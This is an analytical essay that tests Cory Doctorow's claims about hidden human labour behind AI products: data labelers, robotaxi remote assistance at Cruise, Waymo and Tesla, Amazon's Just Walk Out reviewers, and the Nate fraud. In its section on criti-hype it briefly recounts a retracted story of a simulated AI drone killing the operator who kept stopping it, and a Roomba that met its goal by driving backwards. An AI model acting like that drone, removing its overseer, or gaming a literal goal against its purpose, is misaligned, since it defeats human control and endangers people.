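# Cory Doctorow on the Hidden Human Labor Behind "AI" Products

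## What Doctorow argued in January 2024

Cory Doctorow is a science fiction novelist, journalist and activist who writes the blog Pluralistic and has long contributed to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. He coined "enshittification" to describe how online platforms get worse over time, and the American Dialect Society named it word of the year.

In his post *I assure you, an AI didn't write a terrible "George Carlin" routine* (29 January 2024), Doctorow argued that many products sold as automatic rely on hidden human labor, which is work done by people the sellers keep out of sight. He added that the public keeps believing in the automation because so many parties gain from that belief.

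People do at least three different jobs behind AI products, and Doctorow's post moves between them without separating them. Some people label the data that developers use to train software, for example by outlining a tumor in a scan or marking a sentence as abusive. Others do the task in the software's place, such as typing a supposed chatbot's replies. Still others supervise a system while it runs and help when it gets stuck, as remote staff did for the robotaxi company Cruise. *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) cites a 2020 study by Paola Tubaro, Antonio Casilli and Marion Coville that makes a similar division into trainers, verifiers and imitators.

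### The Carlin special and its ancestors

Doctorow wrote the post in response to an hour-long recording called "George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead", in which an imitation of the comedian, who died in 2008, commented on current events. Will Sasso and Chad Kultgen, who host the comedy podcast Dudesy, put it on YouTube on 9 January 2024, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *George Carlin estate settles with podcasters over fake special*. (Doctorow dates it slightly later, to "last week".) A voice at the start introduced itself as an AI that had studied fifty years of Carlin's material. Carlin's estate sued on 25 January. According to the Daily Dot, a spokeswoman for Sasso then told the New York Times that Kultgen had written all of it and that the AI called Dudesy was a fictional character.

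The spokeswoman's admission that people wrote the script is probably true, but it was also convenient for her side, since the estate argued that an AI trained on Carlin's routines would have infringed his copyright. The estate's lawyers said they would establish the truth in court. The parties settled about two months later, and no court looked into it. Smithsonian magazine's *George Carlin A.I. Imitation Case Reaches Settlement* reports that Kultgen's text went into an AI voice generator. The programmer Simon Willison, in *26th January 2024* (2024), also thought the voice was a clone, though he doubted that an AI had written the jokes. The spokeswoman did not confirm whether the voice was AI-generated. Doctorow's opening example therefore probably used AI for the voice but not for the script.

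Doctorow places the special in a long line of hoaxes. The best known is the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing figure in a turban that the Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen unveiled in 1770. Jathan Sadowski, a researcher at Monash University, describes the trick in *Potemkin AI*, published in Real Life magazine. Before each match, Kempelen opened the machine's cabinet to show the audience its gears and wheels. A chess master hid behind this fake machinery, then played the game using magnets and levers.

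Doctorow's next example is Thomas Jefferson, who "replaced his slaves" with dumbwaiters, small lifts that carry dishes between floors. Someone still had to cook the food and load it, and Doctorow's point is that the dumbwaiters hid the enslaved people from dinner guests without replacing any of them. He also repeats a joke, which he attributes to technology workers in India, that "AI" stands for "absent Indians". The joke is evidence of what those workers believe about their industry, but Doctorow gives no figures to support it.

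Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which was named after the hoax, is a doubtful example of hidden human labor. BehanBox's *Living In A Ghost World, These Data Workers Make the Internet Possible* traces it to an Amazon executive, Venky Harinarayan, who needed to remove thousands of duplicate listings from the company's site and proposed giving the job to a network of people. Amazon opened the service in 2005. Employers post small jobs, such as tagging a picture or filling in a survey, and workers around the world do them for small sums. BehanBox says that Amazon marketed the service as automated, but Sadowski, in Real Life, calls it "up front" about its human workers. The name and Jeff Bezos's own slogan for it, "artificial artificial intelligence", support Sadowski's view.

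Sadowski does accept the scholar Lilly Irani's argument that the interface lets an employer command people as if they were software, without having to think about them as workers. This hides the workers in a sense, but the employer who pays for the work knows that people do it. Any deception comes later, if the employer sells the result to somebody else as the output of a machine.

Doctorow calls this pattern Potemkin AI, a term he borrows from Sadowski. It refers to the Russian minister who is said to have built fake villages to impress Catherine II. Sadowski's examples include Facebook's assistant M, which relied on people until the company shut it down, and SpinVox, a voicemail-to-text service whose critics accused it of using human transcribers. Sadowski applies the term more carefully than Doctorow does, and writes that plenty of AI research is not a façade.

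### Five reasons the exaggeration lasts

Doctorow gives four reasons for AI hype to explain why people keep falling for such an old trick. He adds a fifth as a further motive for the critics who repeat the hype.

1. Exaggeration wins investors and customers. A company can build AI into its product on the strength of the promise and then quietly hire people to clean up what the software gets wrong.
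2. Users are embarrassed. Doctorow tells of a friend who was to stream a Canadian awards show in the early days of the web. The data lines failed and nothing went out, but the friend's boss ordered him to carry on pretending. The next day viewers boasted of having watched the show on their computers. Doctorow thinks they had blamed their own browser settings and did not want to admit it, and that people let down by an AI product likewise assume that they are bad at prompting it.
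3. Some sellers believe their own story. His model is Theranos, whose founder faked the results of a diagnostic machine that she was convinced she was about to produce. The Dudesy hosts, he suggests, may have cheated in the same spirit, expecting a real Carlin machine to come along later.
4. Some critics make a living from repeating the sellers' claims in the form of warnings.
5. A fiction of full automation simplifies questions that are tedious to answer. San Francisco's police and transport agency maintained that they could not ticket a robotaxi for a moving violation because nobody was driving it. Doctorow, following the programmer Jamie Zawinski, replies that some person is responsible for every one of these cars (he cites a figure of 1.5 remote overseers per Cruise vehicle), and that officials prefer the fiction to the work of finding out who.

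Doctorow's evidence for these motives consists of anecdotes, including one about a friend he does not name. The motives plausibly explain why a false belief would survive, but they cannot establish that any particular belief about AI is false, because people also have reasons to advertise, enjoy and repeat things that are true. The evidence that these beliefs are false has to come from his examples.

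The fourth reason, criti-hype, is the least obvious of the five and the one Doctorow had worked out most fully beforehand. The term comes from Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, and means criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and turns them into warnings. In *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee*, Doctorow (2023) explained how this works with a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told at a conference. Hamilton said that an AI drone in a simulation had killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from killing the enemy. After the story spread widely, the Royal Aeronautical Society, where he had given the talk, reported his admission that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was only a thought experiment.

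Doctorow offers an explanation for why an officer would invent a story that seems to argue for closing his own department. A drone able to work out that its operator is in the way must be very clever, so the story makes the weapon sound powerful as well as dangerous. A listener may conclude that it needs only a few corrections before it goes into battle. Doctorow compares this to Facebook, whose critics spent years repeating the industry's boast that it had hacked users' dopamine and could steer their behavior. He thinks the boast rested on outdated psychology, but hearing it from Facebook's enemies gave advertisers more reason to pay Facebook's prices. In the Carlin post he applies the same reasoning to jobs. When critics predict mass unemployment, a boss who hopes that AI can replace the staff takes the prediction as confirmation that it can.

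In *Ask Me Anything*, an article in the International Journal of Communication, Bareis (2026) similarly counts talk of an apocalypse among the ways ChatGPT was hyped.

A warning that helps a seller may still be true, so the benefit to the seller is only a reason to check it. An arms manufacturer may profit from reports of how deadly its missiles are, and the missiles may be exactly that deadly. Doctorow's 2023 essay endorses several warnings about AI, including that software tends to meet a goal as literally stated while defeating its purpose. In his example, somebody programmed a Roomba vacuum cleaner to avoid setting off its front bumper, and it learned to drive backwards into the furniture. He objects to warnings that take a great ability for granted. The dispute is then over whether a given system has that ability, which cannot be settled by calling the warning criti-hype.

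Doctorow explains Hamilton in two ways. In 2023 he said the colonel told his story because "it's got a business-model". In 2024 he listed Hamilton under the third reason, as a man so excited by his own invention that he forgot it was untrue. Both explanations could be right, but the retraction doesn't specifically support either.

### The person in the robot suit

One of Doctorow's examples is factually wrong. He writes that Tesla unveiled its humanoid robot Optimus with a flashy show and the promise of a $20,000 machine, but "failed to mention that Optimus was just a person in a robot suit".

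Doctorow combines two Tesla events into one. A person in a robot suit danced on stage at the company's AI Day in August 2021, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, told the audience "obviously that was not real", as Southwell (2021) reported the next day in *Human in Robot Costume Actually Good Metaphor*. The price came from the following year's event, which is the subject of the article Doctorow links to. That article, *Elon Musk reveals Tesla's Optimus robot, not a man in a suit* (Mc Gowran, 2022), describes a real prototype that walked on stage and waved, and a more finished one that staff had to wheel on. It also reports that Musk predicted a price below $20,000 and again acknowledged that the previous year's robot had been a person in a suit.

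A much better example came in October 2024, when Optimus robots poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests at a Tesla event in Burbank. Employees elsewhere remotely oversaw many of these exchanges, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024). The sources said the robots walked by themselves. Musk did not mention the operators in his webcast remarks, although a video posted online appears to show a robot bartender saying that it had human help. One investor who attended said he had been "fooled". Fortune (2025) notes that Musk has since described other Optimus footage as "AI, not tele-operated". *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that by November 2026 a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models had sorted metal brackets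 on working Mercedes-Benz production lines without a human operator. The robot had a 96% success rate in this proof of concept, but the company did not disclose the number of trials.

### The people who label data

Most of the people Doctorow calls clickworkers do not pose as robots. In India, according to BehanBox, they transcribe recordings, rate the answers of AI systems, remove violent material from social media feeds and tag images of diseased organs so that a model can learn to locate tumors. A large technology company owns the product, but a chain of vendors supervises the workers, who often do not know whose system they are working on. Many sign agreements that forbid them to discuss the work. Some work at home on a phone or laptop, and others work in the offices of outsourcing firms such as Accenture.

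Nobody has a good count of these workers. India's labor force survey has a category for data entry clerks but none for this newer work. Estimates collected by BehanBox suggest that India may have about a million data annotators by 2028, and that more than 90% of its annotators come from smaller cities such as Ranchi and Shillong. In a 2023 consultation by the International Labour Organization, the workers' median age was about 26, most were women, and about 64% relied on these small tasks as their main source of income.

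Figures for pay are less reliable. The BehanBox article, which seems to date from autumn 2025, says that people in Kenya work for less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. But Williams and Miceli had already given that figure in September 2023, alongside $15 an hour for contractors in the United States who did similar work for the same client. Because the figure is old and covers one client's work in one country, it is a weak guide to what labelers earn in 2026. Hourly rates can also overstate what workers earn. According to BehanBox, a client may refuse to pay for a spreadsheet of 500 rows if a single entry is wrong, and the worker has no way to appeal. Online influencers in India advertise the work at 100,000 rupees a month, or roughly $1,100.

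The use of human labelers mostly doesn't show that a product is fake. If the workers all went home tonight, Kempelen's Turk would not play another move, but a program that had learned from labeled scans would still mark tumors tomorrow, because the labelers' judgments have already shaped it. It would slowly go out of date, and the company would need people again for the next version. BehanBox reports that Google recently fired more than 200 workers who had been improving chatbots such as Gemini, after they complained of poor pay and precarious conditions, so this labor continues after a product is on sale. But needing people to improve a machine is different from needing them to impersonate one. Labeling does support a complaint about how companies treat and pay the workers and whether anybody hears about them, and that complaint would be just as serious if the software worked perfectly.

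Human workers also sometimes impersonate AI. Williams and Miceli cite research on supposedly AI-powered security cameras whose "algorithm" was a group of workers in Madagascar, who watched the video feeds in shifts, day and night. The product could not run without them. It is unclear how common this is. A London investment firm's survey found no evidence of AI in 40% of 2,830 European start-ups described as AI companies. Williams and Miceli read this as a sign of how widespread concealed labor is. They may be right, but a company without AI could just as easily be selling ordinary software labeled as AI.

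Supervision is the hardest of the three jobs to judge, and Doctorow has described it in conflicting ways. In *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* he called the people who supervise automated processes "ornamental fig-leafs", too inattentive to guard against anything. In the Carlin post he described a robotaxi's remote overseers as the workers who have really replaced the cab driver. The machine is doing the driving, however badly, if its supervisors are ornamental, but not if they have replaced the driver. Which description fits a particular product depends on how often its staff intervene and what they do when they intervene.

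## Cruise robotaxis and the people who supported them

Cruise is the only company for which Doctorow gives a number of supervisors. General Motors bought the self-driving start-up in 2016 for more than $1 billion, according to *Life in the Fast Lane*, an account by ATU, a transit workers' union whose members stand to lose work to robotaxis. In August 2023, California's utilities commission let Cruise and its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco, day and night.

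On 2 October 2023, another car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, as Richter (2023) reported in *Cruise Driverless Vehicles in San Francisco Suspended by California DMV "Effective Immediately"*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had feared a serious accident during his own Cruise ride five days earlier. In *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part II*, Brooks (2023) cited news reports that the company had also misrepresented safety information to regulators. Cruise then stopped all driverless operations, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November.

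### What the figure of 1.5 counted

In the Carlin post, Doctorow writes that Cruise employed 1.5 "skilled technical remote overseers" for every car, and concludes that the company had replaced one low-waged cab driver with 1.5 better-paid remote operators. He had already used the figure in Locus magazine, where *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (Doctorow, 2023) suggested that Cruise might be a bellwether for AI in any work where mistakes are dangerous. If such systems need more people than they replace, few customers will want them.

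In November 2023, the New York Times reported that Cruise's robotaxis were supported by "a vast operations staff, with 1.5 workers per vehicle", a line the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus quotes in *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*. Tripp Mickle, Cade Metz and Yiwen Lu wrote the report, "G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly." DSHR (2023), in *Robotaxi Economics*, thought the economics were the "really devastating part" of the report.

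An operations staff includes more than remote overseers. According to The Robot Report, Cruise also had contract workers who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars, and it laid them off that November. It is unclear whether the Times included these contractors in its figure of 1.5, but the quoted line doesn't limit the count to people watching cars on screens or mention their pay. The misreading is understandable because the Times also reported, in Gizmodo's paraphrase, that the operations staff frequently had to intervene.

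In reply, Cruise told CNBC that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that these assistants helped the cars find their way but did not steer them, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. Vogt wrote on Hacker News that the cars received remote help 2–4% of the time. Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet's human remote assistance system* carries his reply, in which he argued that the Times's figure for how often staff intervened actually counted requests, many of which the car resolved before anyone looked.

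Gizmodo reported that Cruise's cars received help once every four to five miles. If a car averages 10 miles an hour in city traffic (an assumption, for illustration), that means a request about every 24 to 30 minutes. If the car is helped 2–4% of the time, each request takes roughly half a minute to a little over a minute. That is far less work than a driver does, but it is a lot of help for a car sold as driverless, and Marcus, following Brooks, thought the word "autonomous" barely applied.

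Cruise's ratio is consistent with the Times's number only if the 1.5 covers other jobs too. Staffing one assistant position around the clock takes about 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. Spread over 15 to 20 cars, that is 0.21 to 0.28 of an employee per car, which leaves more than 1.2 for everything else. If Cruise had kept 1.5 assistants on duty for each car, they would have spent about 97% of their shifts with no request to answer, even at the top of Vogt's range. Vogt's figures deserve some suspicion, because he had every reason to make the cars look independent and his company was in trouble for misleading regulators. But the Times's wording also supports the broader reading, so the 1.5 was most likely a headcount of the whole operations staff.

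### Why the two readings lead to opposite conclusions

Suppose, for illustration, that a robotaxi runs all 168 hours of the week and each employee works 40. A conventional cab on the same schedule needs one driver at a time, so it needs 4.2 drivers on the payroll. If Cruise employed 1.5 people per car, they worked 60 hours a week in total, an average of about 0.36 people on duty at a time. If instead 1.5 people per car were on duty at any moment, Cruise needed to employ 6.3 people per car.

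| | People employed per car | People on duty per running hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cab with human drivers | 4.2 | 1 |
| Robotaxi, if 1.5 is a headcount | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| Robotaxi, if 1.5 are on duty at once | 6.3 | 1.5 |

Doctorow's conclusion depends on the last row, where the robotaxi uses 50% more labor than the cab and so costs more to staff even if everyone earns a driver's wage. If 1.5 is a headcount, the robotaxi uses about a third of the cab's labor, and Cruise could have paid its staff up to 2.8 times a driver's wage before its wage bill exceeded the cab's.

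No robotaxi runs around the clock, because it has to charge and be cleaned, and demand falls at night. The saving shrinks as running hours fall, and below 60 a week even the headcount reading gives more than one worker-hour per running hour. But the table leaves out the mechanics and cleaners that cab companies also need. It also leaves out sensors, computers and engineers, so Cruise could have saved on drivers and still lost money on every ride.

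Doctorow repeated the figure without correcting it in his later pieces from that winter and spring. Pluralistic's *The real AI automation threat to workers*, published on 11 January 2024, refers to "1.5 high-waged remote technicians" for each driver. In April, Pluralistic's *"Humans in the loop" must detect the hardest-to-spot errors, at superhuman speed* referred to 1.5 "skilled, high-paid human monitors". Other writers have also repeated the figure. Almost three years after the Times report, Guillaud's *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (2026) still gave it as 1.5 workers assisting each Cruise taxi.

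### Advising a car and driving it

The April essay compares the person overseeing a robotaxi to a driving instructor, who must stay alert to stop the pupil from hitting something. Doctorow argues that such vigilance fails. Remote assistance, as the companies describe it, is a different job.

The fullest descriptions come from 2026, when Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts put 14 questions to seven self-driving vehicle companies. His office published the replies in one file. It opens with the answer from Aurora, a self-driving truck company, in which Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that a truck whose request goes unanswered should pull off the road safely by itself. Waymo's letter, in the same file, sets out the procedure in most detail:

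1. The car's software meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a request. It may do this as a precaution, even when it could confidently carry on.
2. The system passes the request to a free agent with the right training for that kind of question.
3. The agent reviews the scene and replies, usually within seconds. The question may be as simple as whether the cabin is clean, or the agent may have to suggest a path around an obstacle. The software keeps control of the car in the meantime, and most of the time it settles the matter before the answer arrives.
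4. The software checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect at that moment, and then follows it, delays it or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, the car holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, which may come from any car in the fleet.

A remote driver, by contrast, steers, brakes and accelerates over a video link, so any delay is dangerous. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report Senator Edward J. Markey's office published after the replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Delay matters less when the car does its own braking, and Waymo says its agents play no part in avoiding collisions as they happen.

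Remote agents' advice can still cause bad driving. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The companies had all said that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but in this case Waymo's did not. Waymo's phrase for the arrangement, "advice, not control", understates the agents' influence on the cars, though one incident is not enough to establish how often their advice causes bad driving.

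### What Waymo and Tesla have disclosed

Nobody can settle the matter by counting Cruise's staff again, because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024 and absorbed the company two months later, according to a timeline by kvynlim, *Cruise Autonomous Vehicle Division*. Waymo has kept growing. The Star reported in *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) that Waymo was sending cars to 15 American cities by August 2026, but that the cars kept meeting situations they could not handle. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, describes a further expansion in October.

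Waymo has published the kind of staffing figure that the Cruise argument lacked. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for about 43 cars. Some of those cars are always parked, so mileage is a better guide. The fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week, or around 340 miles for every hour that an agent was on duty. One person could not drive that far through a city in an hour, so the agents cannot be secretly driving the cars.

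Waymo's 70 agents can't be compared with Cruise's 1.5 workers per car, because they exclude the people who look after the vehicles. Waymo describes its agents as a small part of the staff behind the fleet, and its letter lists mechanics, electricians, security guards and the workers who prepare cars for passengers, without giving a total. A depot worker interviewed in *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) found human feces, and worse, in the back seat. Cab drivers often do this cleaning between fares, and a car without a driver still needs someone to do it.

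About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. The more senior team that deals with collisions and the police is entirely American. Waymo had described remote assistance publicly in 2024, but the Philippine staff became publicly known only when its safety chief was questioned at a Senate hearing in February 2026, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo oversees them through outside vendors and has not disclosed their pay. These agents may cost less than the drivers they replace, the reverse of Doctorow's picture of expensive technicians replacing a cheap driver. His broader complaint that companies keep such workers out of view fits them well.

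Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets an American specialist prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

Tesla gives its remote operators more control over its cars. The company has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, and all its remote operators are employees in Austin or Palo Alto, according to Tesla's letter of March 2026. They can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, lock its doors and reboot its systems. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Tesla says this is rare. It did not say how many operators it has, so outsiders can't calculate a ratio like Waymo's.

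None of the seven companies would say how often remote staff step in. Waymo called the rate a trade secret but said requests per mile had fallen. Motional, another robotaxi developer, disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. These shares suggest that its software learned to get around such obstacles, but they don't show the total number of interactions. People are not driving Waymo's cars, but without the rate, the public can't tell how far the cars could get without human help.

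### Who is responsible for a driverless car

Zawinski's complaint that calling a car driverless obscures who is responsible for it applies beyond San Francisco's refusal to issue tickets. Elsewhere, a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of two police officers on a drunk-driving patrol. The officers stopped the car and told the company about the "glitch", MotorBiscuit reports, but could not write a ticket because there was no human driver.

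Zawinski is right that there is still responsibility when a car has no driver. He is less convincing when he suggests, in Doctorow's summary, that a particular person is formally at fault for each car. Under Waymo's system, an agent may deal with a car for a few seconds and never see it again, and on many trips there may be no agent at all. Blaming the agent would often be unfair, and Zawinski himself warns that such a person can become a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a company's decisions. This could easily happen to the agent in the school bus case.

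The companies' own language doesn't clarify who is responsible. Motional told Markey that its automated system "remains responsible" for the entire task of driving. In engineering terms, this is a reasonable way to say that no person has the controls, but the company, not the software, can pay a fine or appear in court. The company also chose the software, the number of agents and the streets where the car would run.

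## Amazon's checkout-free stores and the reviewers in India

In a store with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, customers pick up what they want, leave without stopping at a till, and get a receipt afterwards. Someone on another continent could in principle work out the whole bill from recorded video, and the customer would notice only a delay. A robotaxi needs an answer within seconds, which limits how much of its work people can do remotely.

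Amazon first used the system in its Amazon Go convenience stores, then put it into larger Amazon Fresh grocery stores and sold it to other retailers. Doctorow wrote about Amazon Go two days after the Carlin post, relying on an anonymous reader. A better-sourced report had come out eight months earlier, but few people noticed it until April 2024.

### From camera footage to a bill

Amazon explains how the system is meant to work in a post on its corporate website. When a customer checks in at the entrance, the software links them to a payment method and assigns a temporary code for the visit. Cameras and weight sensors register when a hand touches a product. The software then works out who took which item and adds it to that customer's virtual cart. When the customer leaves, the code expires and the contents of the cart become the bill.

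In *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech* (Del Rey, 2024), Amazon executive Dilip Kumar described the role people play in this process. He said the software estimates its confidence about each event, and if that falls below a threshold, a person may check the video before the receipt goes out. Staff also study visits that came close to the threshold to learn what would have made the software more confident, he added, and they label who took what in videos to train the algorithms.

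Reviewers do the software's job only when they check a purchase before the receipt is sent. The rest of their work is data labeling, which improves the system but doesn't produce anyone's bill. Both tasks may involve watching a clip of somebody shopping and recording what they took, so it is hard for an outsider, or even an employee in another department, to tell how much of the checkout people were doing.

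### The anonymous reader

In *Three AI insights for hard-charging, future-oriented smartypantses* (2024), Doctorow passed on a message from a reader he called a "multi-decade veteran of Amazon". The reader said the cameras at Amazon Go's launch worked no better than Tesla's self-driving software, and that at least three operators in an Indian call center had to back them up so that a "quorum system" could determine what each customer had done. jmason.ie's *The Mechanical Turk of Amazon Go* (2024) reproduces the passage.

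Doctorow concluded that Amazon had replaced low-paid American clerks with even lower-paid people watching cameras in India. He also complained that Amazon's critics had attacked the company for replacing people with robots, when they should have said it was probably lying about the robots. He thought that accusation would have hurt Amazon more, because investors had pushed up its share price in the hope of robot stores everywhere. He gave no figures for the rise.

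This is weak evidence because it comes from one person whom nobody else can question, and a long career at Amazon doesn't mean that the reader worked on Amazon Go. The detail about three operators is specific, which counts slightly in its favor. But companies often ask several people to label the same training data and keep the majority answer, so a colleague who saw three people judging one clip could have mistaken labeling for checkout work.

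Doctorow was also wrong that nobody had reported on the people behind the cameras. Del Rey says he reported on them before the first Amazon Go store opened to the public, and The Information, a technology news site, described the Indian team in May 2023. Doctorow's complaint is fairer if he meant that such reports had little effect on what people believed. He does not seem to have returned to the subject at any length, since this was the only post on his blog tagged "amazon go" as of January 2026.

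### What The Information reported and how Amazon replied

The Information's May 2023 report, *How Amazon's Big Bet on 'Just Walk Out' Stumbled*, was mainly about a struggling business whose team had trouble controlling costs and had signed few deals with large retail chains. According to the report, Amazon's team in India had more than 1,000 people in mid-2022. Their work included labeling footage to train the software and checking some of the sales.

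*Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites the report's figure of about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales in mid-2022. Amazon's target was between 20 and 50, so it was using at least 14 times as much review as it wanted.

The story spread widely in April 2024, when Amazon announced that it was removing Just Walk Out from its American grocery stores. In many retellings, the 1,000 people became workers in India who watched shoppers on live video. The Information objected that other outlets had distorted its reporting.

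Amazon's replies are not quite consistent. Its website post called it "untrue" that the system relied on human reviewers watching from afar, and described its staff's job as labeling and annotation. But a spokesperson told PYMNTS (*Amazon’s ‘Just Walk Out’ Pivot*) that staff also validated some visits, and Kumar said that people reviewed a "very small percentage" of videos to produce receipts. The website's most specific denial, that staff "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts", can be true even if staff watch recordings later and correct the bill.

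Kumar also disputed the figure of 700 in 1,000. He said Amazon had labeled a large share of the early visits to its bigger stores in order to train the software, but had done so after the receipts went out. He said the figure "sounds high" even for that labeling, but he gave no other number and declined to say what share of receipts people check.

Kumar's explanation is plausible, since new kinds of store need new training data. The reported target is some evidence against it, because a company would naturally set a low target for reviews if they added to the cost of each sale. DeepLearning.AI's article also describes the staff as reviewing cases where the system failed. But a manager might want to cut the cost of labeling too. The figure probably includes both labeling for training and reviews of failed cases, in proportions that only Amazon knows.

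The two sides agree that people in India labeled footage and checked some transactions, but they disagree about how many people did this work, what the figure of 700 refers to, and how many bills depended on a person.

The reported figure is also hard to reconcile with the reader's account. If three people had judged every visit, 1,000 sales would have needed at least 3,000 individual reviews. If the 700 were individual reviews, three-person panels could have covered only about 233 of those sales. Both accounts could be true if Amazon used panels at the launch and had mostly stopped using them by 2022, or if The Information's source counted a panel's decision as one review. The 2022 figure doesn't confirm in either case that people decided every bill.

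### Did Amazon just move the cashiers to India?

Like Doctorow, the Seattle newspaper The Stranger argued that Amazon had sent the work of American cashiers to a country with lower wages. It called this wage arbitrage. The more common term is labor arbitrage, which means cutting costs by moving work to people who are paid less, without reducing the amount of work.

Whether the description fits depends on how many reviews each sale needs and how long each review takes. Suppose a cashier spends two minutes on a customer. If three reviewers each spend two minutes on the same customer, the store has tripled the labor, and it saves money only if each reviewer earns less than a third of the cashier's wage. The table shows the wage below which reviewers cost less than a cashier, under different assumptions.

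| Reviews per sale | Review takes as long as a checkout | Review takes three times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the reader's quorum, on every visit) | 33% of a cashier's wage | 11% |
| 0.7 (reported for mid-2022) | 143% | 48% |
| 0.05 (the top of Amazon's target range) | 2,000% | 667% |

In the first row, the saving comes entirely from low pay, and Doctorow's description is right. In the second, the source of the saving depends on how long each review takes. If a reviewer has to watch a whole shopping trip on video, the system needs cheap labor to save anything. If the reviewer checks only one doubtful moment, Amazon could pay American wages and still spend less than on cashiers. In the last row, the software does nearly all the work, and the reviewers' location hardly matters.

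The size of the Indian team allows a second check. Assuming, for illustration, that its members earned a fifth of an American cashier's wage, 1,000 of them would cost as much as 200 cashiers. Thirty American grocery stores had the system in early 2024. Divided among those stores, 200 cashiers working 40-hour weeks could keep fewer than three tills per store open for 14 hours a day. The reviewers could therefore have cost less than the cashiers they replaced, but the saving might not have covered the cameras, sensors and computers. This comparison is rough because it combines a 2022 headcount with a 2024 count of stores. It also assigns the whole team's cost to the grocery stores, although some of its work was for Amazon Go and some was training that would benefit later stores.

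Labor arbitrage may therefore describe part of what Amazon did, particularly early on, but it doesn't explain why Amazon aimed to reduce reviews to just 20 to 50 per 1,000 sales. A company that planned to rely on low-paid reviewers would have had less reason to set that target.

### What happened to the stores

Amazon removed Just Walk Out from 28 Fresh stores and two Whole Foods stores in the United States in 2024. Axios' *Amazon's no-checkout flop shows AI's limits* (2024) took this as a sign that AI was not ready to work alone in busy physical places. Kumar instead said that people doing a large weekly shop wanted to see a running total, which they could get from Amazon's Dash Cart, a shopping cart with a scanner and a screen. Kumar also said the carts were cheaper, because their cost depends on the number of shoppers, whereas Just Walk Out has to cover the whole floor.

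An Amazon spokesman added that the company was changing the stores' layouts and products, which would have meant significantly retraining Just Walk Out. This suggests that Amazon would have had to pay for the human work repeatedly, since each large change to a store could create more footage for people to label.

The system stayed in use in places where customers buy a few things in a hurry. Michigan Public (2024) reported that it would remain in Amazon Go stores, British grocery stores and dozens of small shops at airports, arenas and hospitals. In April 2024, Amazon counted more than 140 sites run by other companies and expected to more than double that number within the year. Lumen Field, a Seattle stadium, had nine, and reported that transactions per game rose by 85% when it opened its first store with the system. That figure comes from Amazon's marketing, but it points to a benefit that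 Doctorow's account leaves out. A stadium with long half-time queues may buy the system to serve more people, even if it doesn't save on wages.

Amazon Go appears to have closed by early 2026. In a discussion on the forum Hacker News from about January 2026, a user commenting below davidst referred to it in the past tense, saying it "wasn't profitable" and blaming poor execution. A forum comment is weak evidence of why it closed, and even if the user is right, a store can lose money for many reasons unrelated to whether its cameras work.

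### Nate, where people allegedly did nearly everything

Two cases from 2025 help test how far the pattern extends beyond Amazon, but they can't show how common it is, because both became famous as scandals.

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase on any retail website with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did this "without human intervention", and he raised more than $40 million. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that a grand jury had indicted him for securities fraud and wire fraud. Prosecutors allege that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors at a call center in the Philippines typed in the orders. Fortune (2025) reports that there were also workers in Romania.

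The *Complaint* (2025) in a parallel civil case brought by the SEC, the US securities regulator, alleges that Saniger told an investor automation was above 90% when people were processing virtually all orders by hand. Leiva, Kernisky and Magee (2025), lawyers at Holland & Knight, describe allegations that he staged demonstrations with engineers standing by to complete the test purchases. Prosecutors say he also restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees the data was a trade secret.

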